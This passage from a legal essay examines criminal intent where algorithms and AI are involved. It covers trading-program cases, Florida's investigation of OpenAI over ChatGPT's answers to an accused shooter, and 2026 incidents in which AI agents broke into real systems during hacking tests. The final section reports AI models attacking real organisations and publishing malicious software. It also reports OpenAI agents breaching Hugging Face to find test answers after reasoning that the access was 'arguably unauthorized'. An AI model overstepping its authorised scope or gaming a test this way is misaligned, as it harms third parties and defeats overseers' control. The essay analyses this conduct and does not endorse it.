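The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority had left out what was happening when the deal was made, which is usually the most important evidence in a case of mistake. Their test required Boonen to have known in advance that any trade at his price could only be a mistake. Nobody could prove that, because he had allowed for some unfathomable upheaval in the market, even though none had occurred. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and Boonen's own email showed the answer. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

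The majority found this approach artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without a final check of each deal, and a court that added one afterwards would be rewriting their arrangement. That is a fair point against Quoine, which had caused the breakdown and written the terms that made trades irreversible. But Mance's test has the considerable advantage that it works even if nobody had any relevant state of mind when the program was written, because it ascribes to B2C2 the knowledge that Boonen would have had if he had been watching.

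### A trader who ordered a decoy

Boonen's company was cleared because of his reasons for his design. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), by contrast, the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a commodities trader's conviction largely because of how his programs worked. A 2010 federal statute prohibits "spoofing", which it defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Cancelling an order is not itself a crime, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders. The jury therefore had to decide what he intended when his programs placed the orders.

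One round of trading in copper shows the method. Coscia's programs offered five contracts for sale at a quoted price of 32755, slightly above the market. They then placed much larger orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand appear to be rising, and he sold his five contracts at the price he wanted. The programs then did the reverse, placing an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts at falling prices. The market dropped, Coscia bought his five contracts back, and the programs immediately cancelled the large orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks in 2011, the programs repeated this tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million.

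Coscia had commissioned the programs from a programmer, Jeremiah Park, who testified that Coscia wanted something that would act "like a decoy" and help to "pump" the market. Park designed them to cancel the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had gone through in full. They also cancelled a large order if another trader accepted even part of it. That last rule is the hardest to explain innocently, since someone who really wants 50 contracts does not usually withdraw after being sold the first ten. The small orders had no such rule. When a regulator's lawyers asked him why, Coscia replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that it reduced his risk and that he had thought it was common sense.

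The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders led to a trade, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders. The Seventh Circuit accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that the evidence as a whole allowed a jury to find the intent. The judges also explained why the statute does not cover ordinary conditional orders. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, lapses unless someone accepts all of it at once, but the trader who places it hopes that someone will. Coscia received a three-year sentence.

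The jurors could treat the programs as evidence much like a written plan. A programmed rule for cancelling orders exists before the orders are placed, so it is better evidence of what Coscia intended beforehand than the cancellations alone. It also would not matter if he was not thinking about a particular order when his computer placed it, because he had formed the intention when he commissioned the programs, and they carried it out each time they ran.

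Coscia went to prison for his own intention, and Park, the programmer, was a witness, although lawyers may describe both this case and *Quoine* as depending on the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine* the programmer was also a director of the company, so the judges did not have to decide which role mattered. They referred to the knowledge of the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", so lawyers could argue over whose knowledge counts when a firm buys software from a contractor who has secretly built in a trap. If a large firm divided the work among many employees, a court would have to decide whether to combine what each of them knew.

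### Why programs can make contracts

The Singapore judges found it much easier to decide whether the programs had made contracts at all. They cited a 2007 English decision that bound insurers to policies their software had issued, even though the insurers did not yet know the policies existed. That decision drew on a case about a car park with an automatic ticket machine. The owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying.

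These cases are easy because courts decide whether a contract exists by looking at what each side's conduct conveyed to the other. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia, a man who had agreed to sell his farm said he had been joking. He had written the agreement on the back of a restaurant bill after several drinks, and had whispered to his wife that it was a joke, making sure the buyer did not hear. The judges relied on what the buyer could observe. The two men had talked for about forty minutes, the seller had rewritten the note so that his wife could sign too, and it included a condition about the title to the land. The court held that "mental assent" is not necessary. If a person can form a contract without mental assent, a program's lack of it is no obstacle either.

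The Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia recognised one exception. A person's hidden meaning matters if the other side knows about it, so the seller might have kept his farm if the buyer had overheard the whisper. Quoine's defence was similar to this exception. Courts can decide whether two programs have made a contract without considering anyone's state of mind, but they have to consider it when deciding whether one side took advantage of the other's error.

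*Automated transaction*, a West Virginia statute, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The provision comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. But they foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition when such programs arrived.

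The Act does require intent for an electronic signature. A click or a typed name counts only if a person adopts it "with the intent to sign the record". When an AI agent clicks "I agree" on a page that its user never sees, a court would probably have to find that intent in the user's earlier decision to let the agent shop. This resembles the reasoning in the trading cases, and it becomes less convincing the further the purchase is from what the user had in mind.

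### When nobody chose the strategy

The Singapore majority confined their rule to deterministic programs, which is not quite the right boundary. Once its developer has stopped training it and removed any randomness, a neural network also gives the same output for the same input, yet the developer may not know what that output will be. The rule worked because Boonen could explain why he had set a fallback price. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". But the difficulty starts earlier, with any program that follows rules no person chose.

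Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that many legal tests of intention will stop working when programs learn from data. In Bathaee's view, programs have no intentions, so courts have to look for those of the designer or user. With older software, they could read the program's instructions. But a system that learns from data spreads what it has learned across thousands of artificial neurons, or draws distinctions using hundreds of variables at once, and its designer often cannot tell why it does what it does.

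Bathaee separates "weak" black boxes from "strong" ones. Investigators can probe a weak black box to get a rough ranking of the information that influenced it, but they cannot reconstruct how a strong one reached its decision, even after the event.

The article's main example is a program whose creator tells it only to make money trading shares. It can read the news, follow prices and use a Twitter account. It becomes profitable, and the creator notices that it places many orders, withdraws some of them, and has started retweeting news stories before and after its trades. Then the price of a share that it often trades collapses, and the program makes money. Investors sue, alleging that it manipulated the market with phantom orders and spread false statements. Federal law requires them to prove that the defendant had a culpable state of mind. The creator can truthfully reply that he never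 designed the program to do either of these things and cannot say what part they play in its strategy. Bathaee concludes that the creator will almost never be liable if liability depends on whether he intended the effect.

Two other kinds of legal test have similar problems. Some rules depend on a person's reasons, as when an investor challenges a bank's published valuation of the houses behind its mortgages. If a black box produced the valuation, the bank may have no reasons to examine. Other rules use intent to limit who can bring a claim, as American constitutional law does by requiring proof of discriminatory intent. Someone treated unfairly by a government's computer program might never be able to meet that requirement.

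Suppose that B2C2 in *Quoine* had instead trained a neural network on years of trading records and told it only to maximise profit. The network might learn to ask 10 bitcoin for an ether whenever orders ran low, because a few buyers had accepted such offers in the past. Those buyers might all have been victims of a breakdown, although nobody at B2C2 had decided to exploit breakdowns. On the majority's reasoning, B2C2 would probably keep the money unless somebody there had noticed the pattern. Mance's reasoning would require B2C2 to give it back, because a reasonable trader would still see that something had gone wrong. B2C2 would therefore benefit from not understanding its own software under the majority's approach, which is a good reason for courts not to extend that approach to learned systems.

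### How much of the problem remains

Bathaee reads Coscia's conviction as resting on Park's testimony and expects most cases to have no such witness, but this reading understates the other evidence. Most of the items the Seventh Circuit listed came from trading records, which an exchange would also hold for a learned program. Investigators could then rerun the program on old market data without its large orders to see whether the small ones still made money. They would fail with a truly strong black box, but Bathaee describes strong and weak black boxes as idealisations, and a real system may fit neither category exactly.

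But these methods show only what the program does. In Coscia's case, the figures helped to prove his intention because he had asked for software that would produce them. If a program learned its behavior, such figures might support the claim that the program itself had a functional intention to cancel, and some researchers have proposed formal definitions for testing such claims. However, the spoofing statute applies to a "person", and a pattern that nobody planned or noticed is not evidence of any person's intention.

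The creator of the retweeting program can read the same records as a prosecutor. If he sees that it cancels nearly all its large orders and that prices move each time, and he leaves it running, he is close to the programmer the Singapore judges had in mind when they extended the period for assessing a programmer's knowledge up to the time of the contract. Bathaee accepts this in a footnote, suggesting that a trader in that position may be wilfully blind if he neither monitors nor limits the program. The argument that intent tests fail is therefore strongest for harm a program does before anyone has a reason to check it.

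Even then, knowledge may not be enough. Bathaee cites a ruling that a person who knows his actions might affect the market does not manipulate commodity prices unless influencing them was his "conscious object". Wilful blindness would not be enough either. A trader who is practically certain that his program will cancel an order might be said to intend the cancellation in the broad sense used in tort. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether that would satisfy the spoofing statute, because Coscia had asked for a decoy.

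The instructions are also evidence. An instruction to "maximise profit" reveals little, but many newer systems take instructions in ordinary language, and a trader who asks one for a decoy order leaves a record as damaging as Park's testimony. If the instructions were innocent and nobody noticed what the program was doing, an acquittal may be the right result. Bathaee counts such an acquittal as a failure of the intent test, but investors could still recover their losses under a civil rule that does not require intent.

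Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that depends on how closely people supervise a system and how well they can understand it. If they supervise a system they can understand, the ordinary tests still apply. If they supervise a system they cannot understand, their willingness to rely on it is evidence of their state of mind. If a transparent system runs by itself, liability depends on whether its creator or user took reasonable care in testing, limiting and monitoring it, as an employer should with staff. People who let a black box run unsupervised bear the risks of its opacity, even if they neither foresaw nor intended the harm.

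This last rule is hard to reconcile with the article's rejection of strict liability. Bathaee argues that strict liability makes sense only if developers can predict harm well enough to prevent it or insure against it, and that the unpredictable cost would drive small companies out of the market. But the article accepts something equivalent to strict liability for autonomous systems in dangerous settings, including highly interconnected markets, where a trading program would normally operate. Prediction also matters less than Bathaee suggests, because a developer who cannot predict what a program will do can still cap the size of its trades, remove its access to Twitter or decide not to release it. Insurers can set a price from past losses without knowing the cause of each one, although a new system will have little loss history.

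Bathaee recommends relaxing the tests for autonomous systems so that negligence is enough. In criminal cases, this raises the same difficulty as Ayres and Balkin's proposal. It could be fair to make the creator of the retweeting program compensate investors for letting it publish anything without checks. Before sending him to prison, a court should require, at a minimum, proof that he had seen what the program was doing and let it continue.

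## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. It concerns answers that ChatGPT gave to Phoenix Ikner, a student accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU) a year earlier. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Michael Coscia's programmer could tell a jury that Coscia had asked for a decoy, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help anyone kill.

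Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba died in the attack on 17 April 2025. CBS News' *Lawsuit against OpenAI details ChatGPT's alleged role in FSU shooting* (2026) and Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) put the number of injured at five, while Newsday and the state's lawyers put it at six. The most likely explanation is that five people survived gunshot wounds and a sixth was hurt in some other way. Neither figure includes Ikner, whom campus police shot in the jaw. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial will not start until June 2027, as Chaney (2026) reports in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

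### What Ikner asked

The local prosecutor's office released thousands of Ikner's exchanges with ChatGPT, covering about a year. According to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), many were about loneliness, Christianity, losing weight or a video game, and ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he see a counsellor. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and earlier school shootings. In April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and how many victims it would take to get national coverage. He also asked how certain guns worked, whether school shooters were in maximum-security prisons, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered in detail. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate civil case, alleges that ChatGPT was still explaining how to operate a handgun minutes before the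 attack.

In the messages that WKMG ClickOrlando quotes, Ikner never says that he is planning to shoot anyone. Accounts differ about the order of his questions. WKMG ClickOrlando puts the one about the country's reaction before those about guns and the student union. According to the state's complaint, he asked the other questions first and then asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at FSU. The order affects how much anyone answering him could have worked out at the time.

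OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". It told FOX 13 Seattle, for *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, that after the shooting it had identified an account believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police. The defense that the information was public is weaker than it sounds, because someone who marks up a public street map for a burglar has still helped him. OpenAI needs to deny that anyone meant to help.

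### The subpoenas and the position in December 2026

Uthmeier's prosecutors ordered OpenAI to hand over its policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also wanted organisation charts and lists of ChatGPT staff for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. These documents could show who was responsible for safety and what rules they followed. The published list does not mention internal messages, or records of whether OpenAI's systems had flagged Ikner's account before the attack. Those would be better evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew.

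Uthmeier admitted that he was in "uncharted territory" and did not yet know whether OpenAI was criminally liable. On 1 June the state sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over allegedly deceptive practices. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the criminal investigation as ongoing. On 8 September Uthmeier said he would seek new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Later that month he asked for an order in the civil case to prevent development at OpenAI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). By early December no criminal charges against the company had become public.

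### What Florida requires of someone who aids a crime

Section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes makes anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime a principal in the first degree. The state can prosecute a helper for the murder itself, even if the helper was not present.

Uthmeier's announcement summarised this rule without mentioning intention. The statute does not mention it either, but Florida's courts require it. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the helper must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done", and must have done or said something that was meant to assist the crime and did assist it. In *Staten v. State* (1988), a case about a getaway driver, the Florida Supreme Court also required that the helper intend the crime to take place and do something to assist it. Just Security explains that under federal law, too, a person who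 aids a crime must generally act with the purpose of seeing it succeed, and that knowing about it is not enough.

The rule protects people whose ordinary work is useful to criminals. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case about a man who ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He gave them the usual service at the usual price. The court held that his knowledge did not make him a party to their crimes, because he had no stake in the crimes and did not intend to further them. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, expects OpenAI's developers to have much the same defence.

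*Lauria* is less helpful to them than this suggests, because the case concerned a minor offence. The judges said that when a crime is serious, a court may infer that a supplier who knew about it also intended it. Florida's courts do not have to follow a California decision, but jurors anywhere might reason this way. If a man knows that someone is about to attack a building and tells the attacker when it will be full, few people will believe that he did not care whether the attack happened.

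### Would a person have been guilty?

In his counterfactual, Uthmeier replaces ChatGPT with a person but does not specify what that person was thinking. If Ikner had sent the same messages to a telephone enquiry service staffed by people, an operator who hated the university and hoped for a massacre would be guilty of murder. An operator who was sure what Ikner was planning, but kept answering because the service paid for each answer, might also be guilty if a jury inferred intent in the way the *Lauria* judges suggested. But an operator who looked up the union's busiest hours, believing Ikner was a student writing about the media, would not be guilty of murder.

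So much depends on how clear Ikner's plan was. Sheppard thinks he "had made his intentions clear", though that is easier to say after the shooting. Read together, the questions are alarming, and many people would have stopped answering. But plenty of people ask about school shootings without planning one, and knowledge in the Model Penal Code's sense requires practical certainty. An operator who strongly suspected the truth and kept answering would be reckless, which in Florida might support a manslaughter charge. Even that charge would be difficult to prove, because the defence would argue that the shooter's own decision caused the deaths. Uthmeier's prosecutors may have seen messages that show more than the published ones do, and they may well be right that they would charge such a person, but a murder conviction would be harder to get.

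The inference from knowledge to intention is also much weaker for a program than for a human being. Most people who realise that they are talking to a would-be killer have strong reasons to stop, so someone who keeps helping probably has a motive. ChatGPT had been answering Ikner's questions about exercise and video games in much the same way, which suggests that it was disposed to answer questions, not to bring about a shooting. If it had a functional intention that the attack take place, it would probably have returned to the subject when he dropped it, or suggested another plan if something got in the way. The published exchanges do not show this. The state alleges that ChatGPT "proactively" aids dangerous activities, and it apparently did volunteer some information about ammunition, but it also volunteers information to people who ask about recipes.

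### From the chatbot to the company

Even if a human operator would have been guilty, that would not make OpenAI guilty. Courts usually convict companies by attributing an employee's crime to the employer. The leading decision is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railroad and its assistant traffic manager had broken a federal law against giving secret discounts to favoured customers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad could be criminally liable for its employee's conduct because a company can act only through its agents. According to Just Security, the employee must have been acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

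Uthmeier is therefore right that there is "nothing new" about corporate crime. In 1999 Florida charged SabreTech, a maintenance firm, with manslaughter and third-degree murder. Third-degree murder in Florida does not require an intention to kill. SabreTech's workers had mishandled oxygen generators carried on a ValuJet airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1996, killing 110 people. The firm eventually pleaded no contest to a single offence involving hazardous waste.

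In *New York Central* and the SabreTech case, prosecutors could point to employees' actions. No OpenAI employee wrote the answers to Ikner, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company read them before the shooting. The counterfactual substitutes an imaginary employee, but a court cannot attribute that employee's guilt to OpenAI. Prosecutors need either a real person at OpenAI who had the required state of mind or a new rule that lets them rely on ChatGPT's.

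Prosecutors might try to build the company's state of mind from what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing over several cheques for smaller sums. The bank should have reported these withdrawals but did not. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved the instruction because it thought a company should not escape liability by dividing up its work so that nobody sees the whole.

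Other courts have resisted this idea. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., hearing a civil fraud case against Science Applications International Corporation, refused to let jurors piece together guilty knowledge from information held by different employees. In the bank's case, combined knowledge was not enough to convict, because jurors also had to find that the bank had broken the rule wilfully.

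Suppose that one OpenAI employee knew from tests that ChatGPT would discuss attacks, another knew how often the filters missed such conversations, and a third had seen an alert about Ikner's account. A court that combined their knowledge could conclude that OpenAI knew all of this. It could not conclude that OpenAI intended a murder, because combining what the employees knew does not create an intent that none of them had.

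### What prosecutors would have to show

Just Security compares two federal prosecutions to show when a business's help to criminals becomes purposeful. Managers of Backpage, a website full of advertisements for prostitution, had staff who rewrote the advertisements to disguise what was for sale and coached customers on getting past the site's moderators. Two managers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. FedEx, by contrast, allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from officials, but it treated the pharmacies like its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial.

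OpenAI looks more like FedEx. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, mostly for lawful purposes, and there is no sign that the company designed it to attract killers. One of Just Security's factors counts against OpenAI, because ChatGPT gave Ikner detailed help specific to his questions. But detailed help was evidence of intention at Backpage because an employee had to read an advertisement before improving it, whereas ChatGPT gives everyone specific answers without an employee reading anything.

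*When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) describes a publisher that came closer to liability, though it had never met the killer. In 1993, James Perry murdered three people after following at least 20 instructions from a book called *Hit Man*. A lawyer for the victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder, and the case settled. Unlike OpenAI, Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of a preliminary ruling, that it intended criminals to use its product to plan murders, so the judges did not have to decide how anyone could prove that intent.

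Uthmeier has described looking for something less than intention. Michigan Public quotes him as saying his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". (FOX 13 Seattle quotes the last phrase as "should have known what".) He added that people should be held accountable if they knew that such events *might* happen and continued to run the business for profit. That describes negligence, or at most recklessness, and neither is enough to make someone a principal to murder in Florida. Uthmeier may be considering a lesser charge, but then the comparison with a person facing a murder charge has little to do with his case.

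Lesser charges are difficult too. Just Security notes that Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and left it unchanged to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford. OpenAI's link to the deaths at FSU is less direct than Ford's link to the Pinto deaths, because a customer decided to kill the victims at FSU.

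The most useful evidence would show that particular people at OpenAI knew about Ikner. An attack in British Columbia in February 2026 suggests what that evidence might look like. Michigan Public reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI's systems had flagged that suspect's account months earlier, and that some staff had been worried enough to consider calling the police. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. A prosecutor with similar records about Ikner could name the employees and prove what they had read. But people who decide not to call the police don't usually intend for an attack to happen, and they may have thought that banning the account was enough. The records would therefore support a claim of recklessness or negligence much better than a charge of aiding murder.

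### Could ChatGPT be the offender?

Florida's statutes define a "person" to include corporations and other groups, but not software. Uthmeier accepts that ChatGPT is not a person. But the legislature could change the definition, and some scholars have argued that a program could meet the other requirements of criminal law.

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli law professor, made the best-known case for holding AI systems criminally liable in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). He argued that a crime consists of an act and a mental element, and that anything capable of both can commit one. He defined knowledge as receiving factual information through the senses and understanding it, which a machine can do with cameras, microphones and software that analyses what they record. He defined intention as having a purpose, which a program can also have. He conceded that a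 machine could not feel hatred or love, but few offences require either. The program's guilt would not excuse its programmers or users, and prosecutors could charge them too.

Hallevy also adapted the punishments. Deleting a program would correspond to the death penalty, and switching it off for a fixed period would correspond to prison. A program could perform community service by working for the public.

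On this account, ChatGPT might have known what Ikner was planning, if it processed his messages in a way that amounted to understanding them. But to be guilty, it would also need to have had the purpose that a murder take place. Its most obvious purpose was to answer questions, and Hallevy's definition gives no reason to attribute the user's purpose to it too. So even if a legislature adopted his theory, a court might have to acquit ChatGPT. The proposed punishments are also odd. Developers already withdraw old models when they have better ones, and nobody thinks of this as an execution. If a court switched ChatGPT off for a year, the harm would fall on OpenAI and its users, whom the court would not have convicted.

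The deeper objection is that punishment is meant for someone who can be blamed. Unlike a tax of the same size, a fine expresses condemnation, and condemning someone makes sense only if they could have understood why the act was wrong and refrained for that reason. Sheppard compares a chatbot to an animal or a young child. Young children have intentions, and the five-year-old who moved the chair in *Garratt v. Dailey* could be liable in tort. But at common law no court could have convicted him of a crime, because he was under seven. Proving that a program had a functional intention would therefore not show that it deserved punishment.

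Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examine this objection in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), focusing on cases where a program causes serious harm and there is no human criminal whom prosecutors could identify and convict. Their answer relies partly on corporations, which feel no guilt but which courts still convict. A legislature could attribute a person's state of mind to a program, as it does with a company, or create offences that need no mental element. They also consider whether a program could itself be culpable if it pursued goals and took too little account of other people's legally protected interests. Punishing it might deter developers, who would not want to lose a valuable system, and might show victims that the state took the wrong seriously.

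Abbott and Sarch nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified. It would require radical legal changes, including some form of legal personality for programs, and it might be costly. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would work better. Punishment is also less useful against a program than against a company. A conviction can persuade a company's directors to behave differently, because they understand the condemnation and want to avoid another. A program would have to be retrained, and a regulator can order that without a trial. The FSU shooting also doesn't leave the gap that worries Abbott and Sarch, since the state already has a man to try for the murders.

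### The "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind

Sheppard accepts that a chatbot has no guilty mind and that existing law does not cover it, but does not want to leave the problem to regulators. Sheppard suggests allowing prosecution based on the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has "full knowledge" of a highly foreseeable crime and still produces answers that unequivocally help with it.

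Sheppard's test requires only the equivalent of knowledge, not of intention. Lauria had knowledge and went free, so a chatbot could be guilty under the test where a human who knew the same facts and gave the same help would be innocent. A true equivalent of an accomplice's state of mind would be a disposition to work towards the crime, and the published exchanges with Ikner contain little evidence of one. "Full knowledge" is also hard to establish when the user has not announced a plan. Sheppard supports the argument partly with ChatGPT's statements that it forms no goals and is indifferent to what happens, but a model's descriptions of itself are poor evidence either way.

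Sheppard then asks "whom would we punish and how?", which is the hardest part of the proposal, but leaves the question for another column. If the state punished the chatbot, the objections to Hallevy would apply. If it punished the developers, it would be imprisoning people for knowledge that only their program had. If it punished the company, it would be fining OpenAI without proving that anyone there did anything wrong. Such a fine might be defensible as a form of strict liability, but then a court would have no obvious reason to examine the chatbot's functional state of mind.

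Espy (2026), in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, reports that Uthmeier wants criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes". The proposal suggests some doubt about whether existing law is adequate, though a prosecutor may want a clearer statute even when it is. The drafters would have to explain when a chatbot has engaged in a crime that requires intention. If they told courts to ask whether a person would have been guilty, jurors would need to know what to assume that person was thinking.

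## AI agents that broke into real computer systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that AI agents had entered other organisations' computers during tests. A person who does this knowingly commits a crime. The agents carried out the intrusions themselves, whereas ChatGPT only answered Ikner's questions.

Developers test how well a new model can hack before they release it, to learn what safeguards it needs. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer runs the model without some of the filters that protect its public products, and is supposed to seal the exercise off from the internet.

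On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. None of the instructions specified which systems the model could attack.

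The models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise and continued the attack. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, concluded that the system was real, and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then entered a security firm's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

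OpenAI's incident was larger. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents got out of their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. Most ran on an unreleased model. The agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

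In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports for the Associated Press that Meta blamed a misconfiguration for a break-in at one company and that Google made a similar disclosure.

### What the hacking laws require

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The 1984 version said "knowingly", but Congress changed the word in 1986 because, the Senate committee responsible explained, it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. The Act covers recklessness only for damage that follows an intentional and unauthorised access. Citing the Justice Department's website, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew,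 when entering the computer, why the access was unauthorised.

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence only if they intend to secure access to a program or data and know at the time that the access is unauthorised. More serious offences in the Act cover recklessness about damage, but they too apply only to someone who knows that their conduct is unauthorised.

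Someone who accesses a computer while only suspecting that they lack permission therefore has a good defence in Britain and probably one in the United States. Believing that the law allows the access is not a good defence for someone who knows all the facts. Just Security explains that a person can act "knowingly" in American criminal law without knowing that the act is illegal.

### A human tester with the same instructions

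Suppose Anthropic had hired a human tester and told her what it told Claude. She finds a company with the right name, sees that it is real, and assumes that somebody has arranged for it to take part. She intends to enter its systems, but if she honestly and mistakenly believes she has permission, she does not know that her access is unauthorised. She therefore commits no offence under the UK Act, even if her assumption was foolish. The company might still sue her for carelessness, since she never asked for a list of targets.

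Opus 4.7 did roughly that. Anthropic tested the comparison by editing what the model had just read at various points in the record and restarting it from there. The model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its assumption about permission affected its behaviour.

The research model resembles a tester who stops as soon as she realises her mistake, and no prosecutor would be interested in her. (When Anthropic restarted that model, it usually carried on, so its stopping may have been luck.)

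Mythos 5 is much harder to classify. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that one website "smells like the REAL internet", and then that publishing the software would not be acceptable if the internet were real. It concluded that it was probably in a simulation and never seriously reconsidered. Later it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic wrote in July that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 went to that this was no longer just an exercise. A jury might well agree, and infer that a human tester who carried on knew this.

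In July Anthropic also said that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the material from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly included that conclusion about 1% of the time.

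A tester who pleads honest mistake is claiming that she would have stopped if she had known the target was real. Another experiment bears directly on that defence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the software, and added evidence that the internet was real. In about 88% of trials, the model then acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real, compared with 11% without the evidence. But it went ahead just as often, in about 45% of trials. Only telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet reliably kept it from publishing by that route.

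Anthropic calls this "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. The Model Penal Code also requires the person to be conscious of the risk, and the evidence that the model was conscious of it is weaker. When researchers stopped the transcript shortly after the model committed to its plan and asked about the consequences, most of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. But the question may have introduced a possibility that the model was not otherwise considering. Researchers also examined the model's internal workings and found only weak evidence that it was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

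Warnings also lost much of their effect on the model within a few steps, which does not usually happen with people. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when three steps came in between. Anthropic calls this "momentum", and it looks more like that than like a decision to run a risk.

A human tester with Mythos 5's record would have been at least reckless. Both hacking statutes require more than recklessness about permission, so the outcome of her trial would depend on whether the jury believed that she had convinced herself she was in a simulation.

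A human with the OpenAI agents' record would be in far more trouble. In its reasoning, one agent identified Hugging Face as a third party, described the access as "arguably unauthorized", noted that it could be risky, and added "Yet goal solution". A person who had typed that before helping with a break-in could not plausibly claim an honest mistake. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read "like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That is a fair description of OpenAI's reports, but the substitution works less well for Anthropic's, because a human employee could say that the company had told her it was all a simulation.

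### What the companies' staff knew

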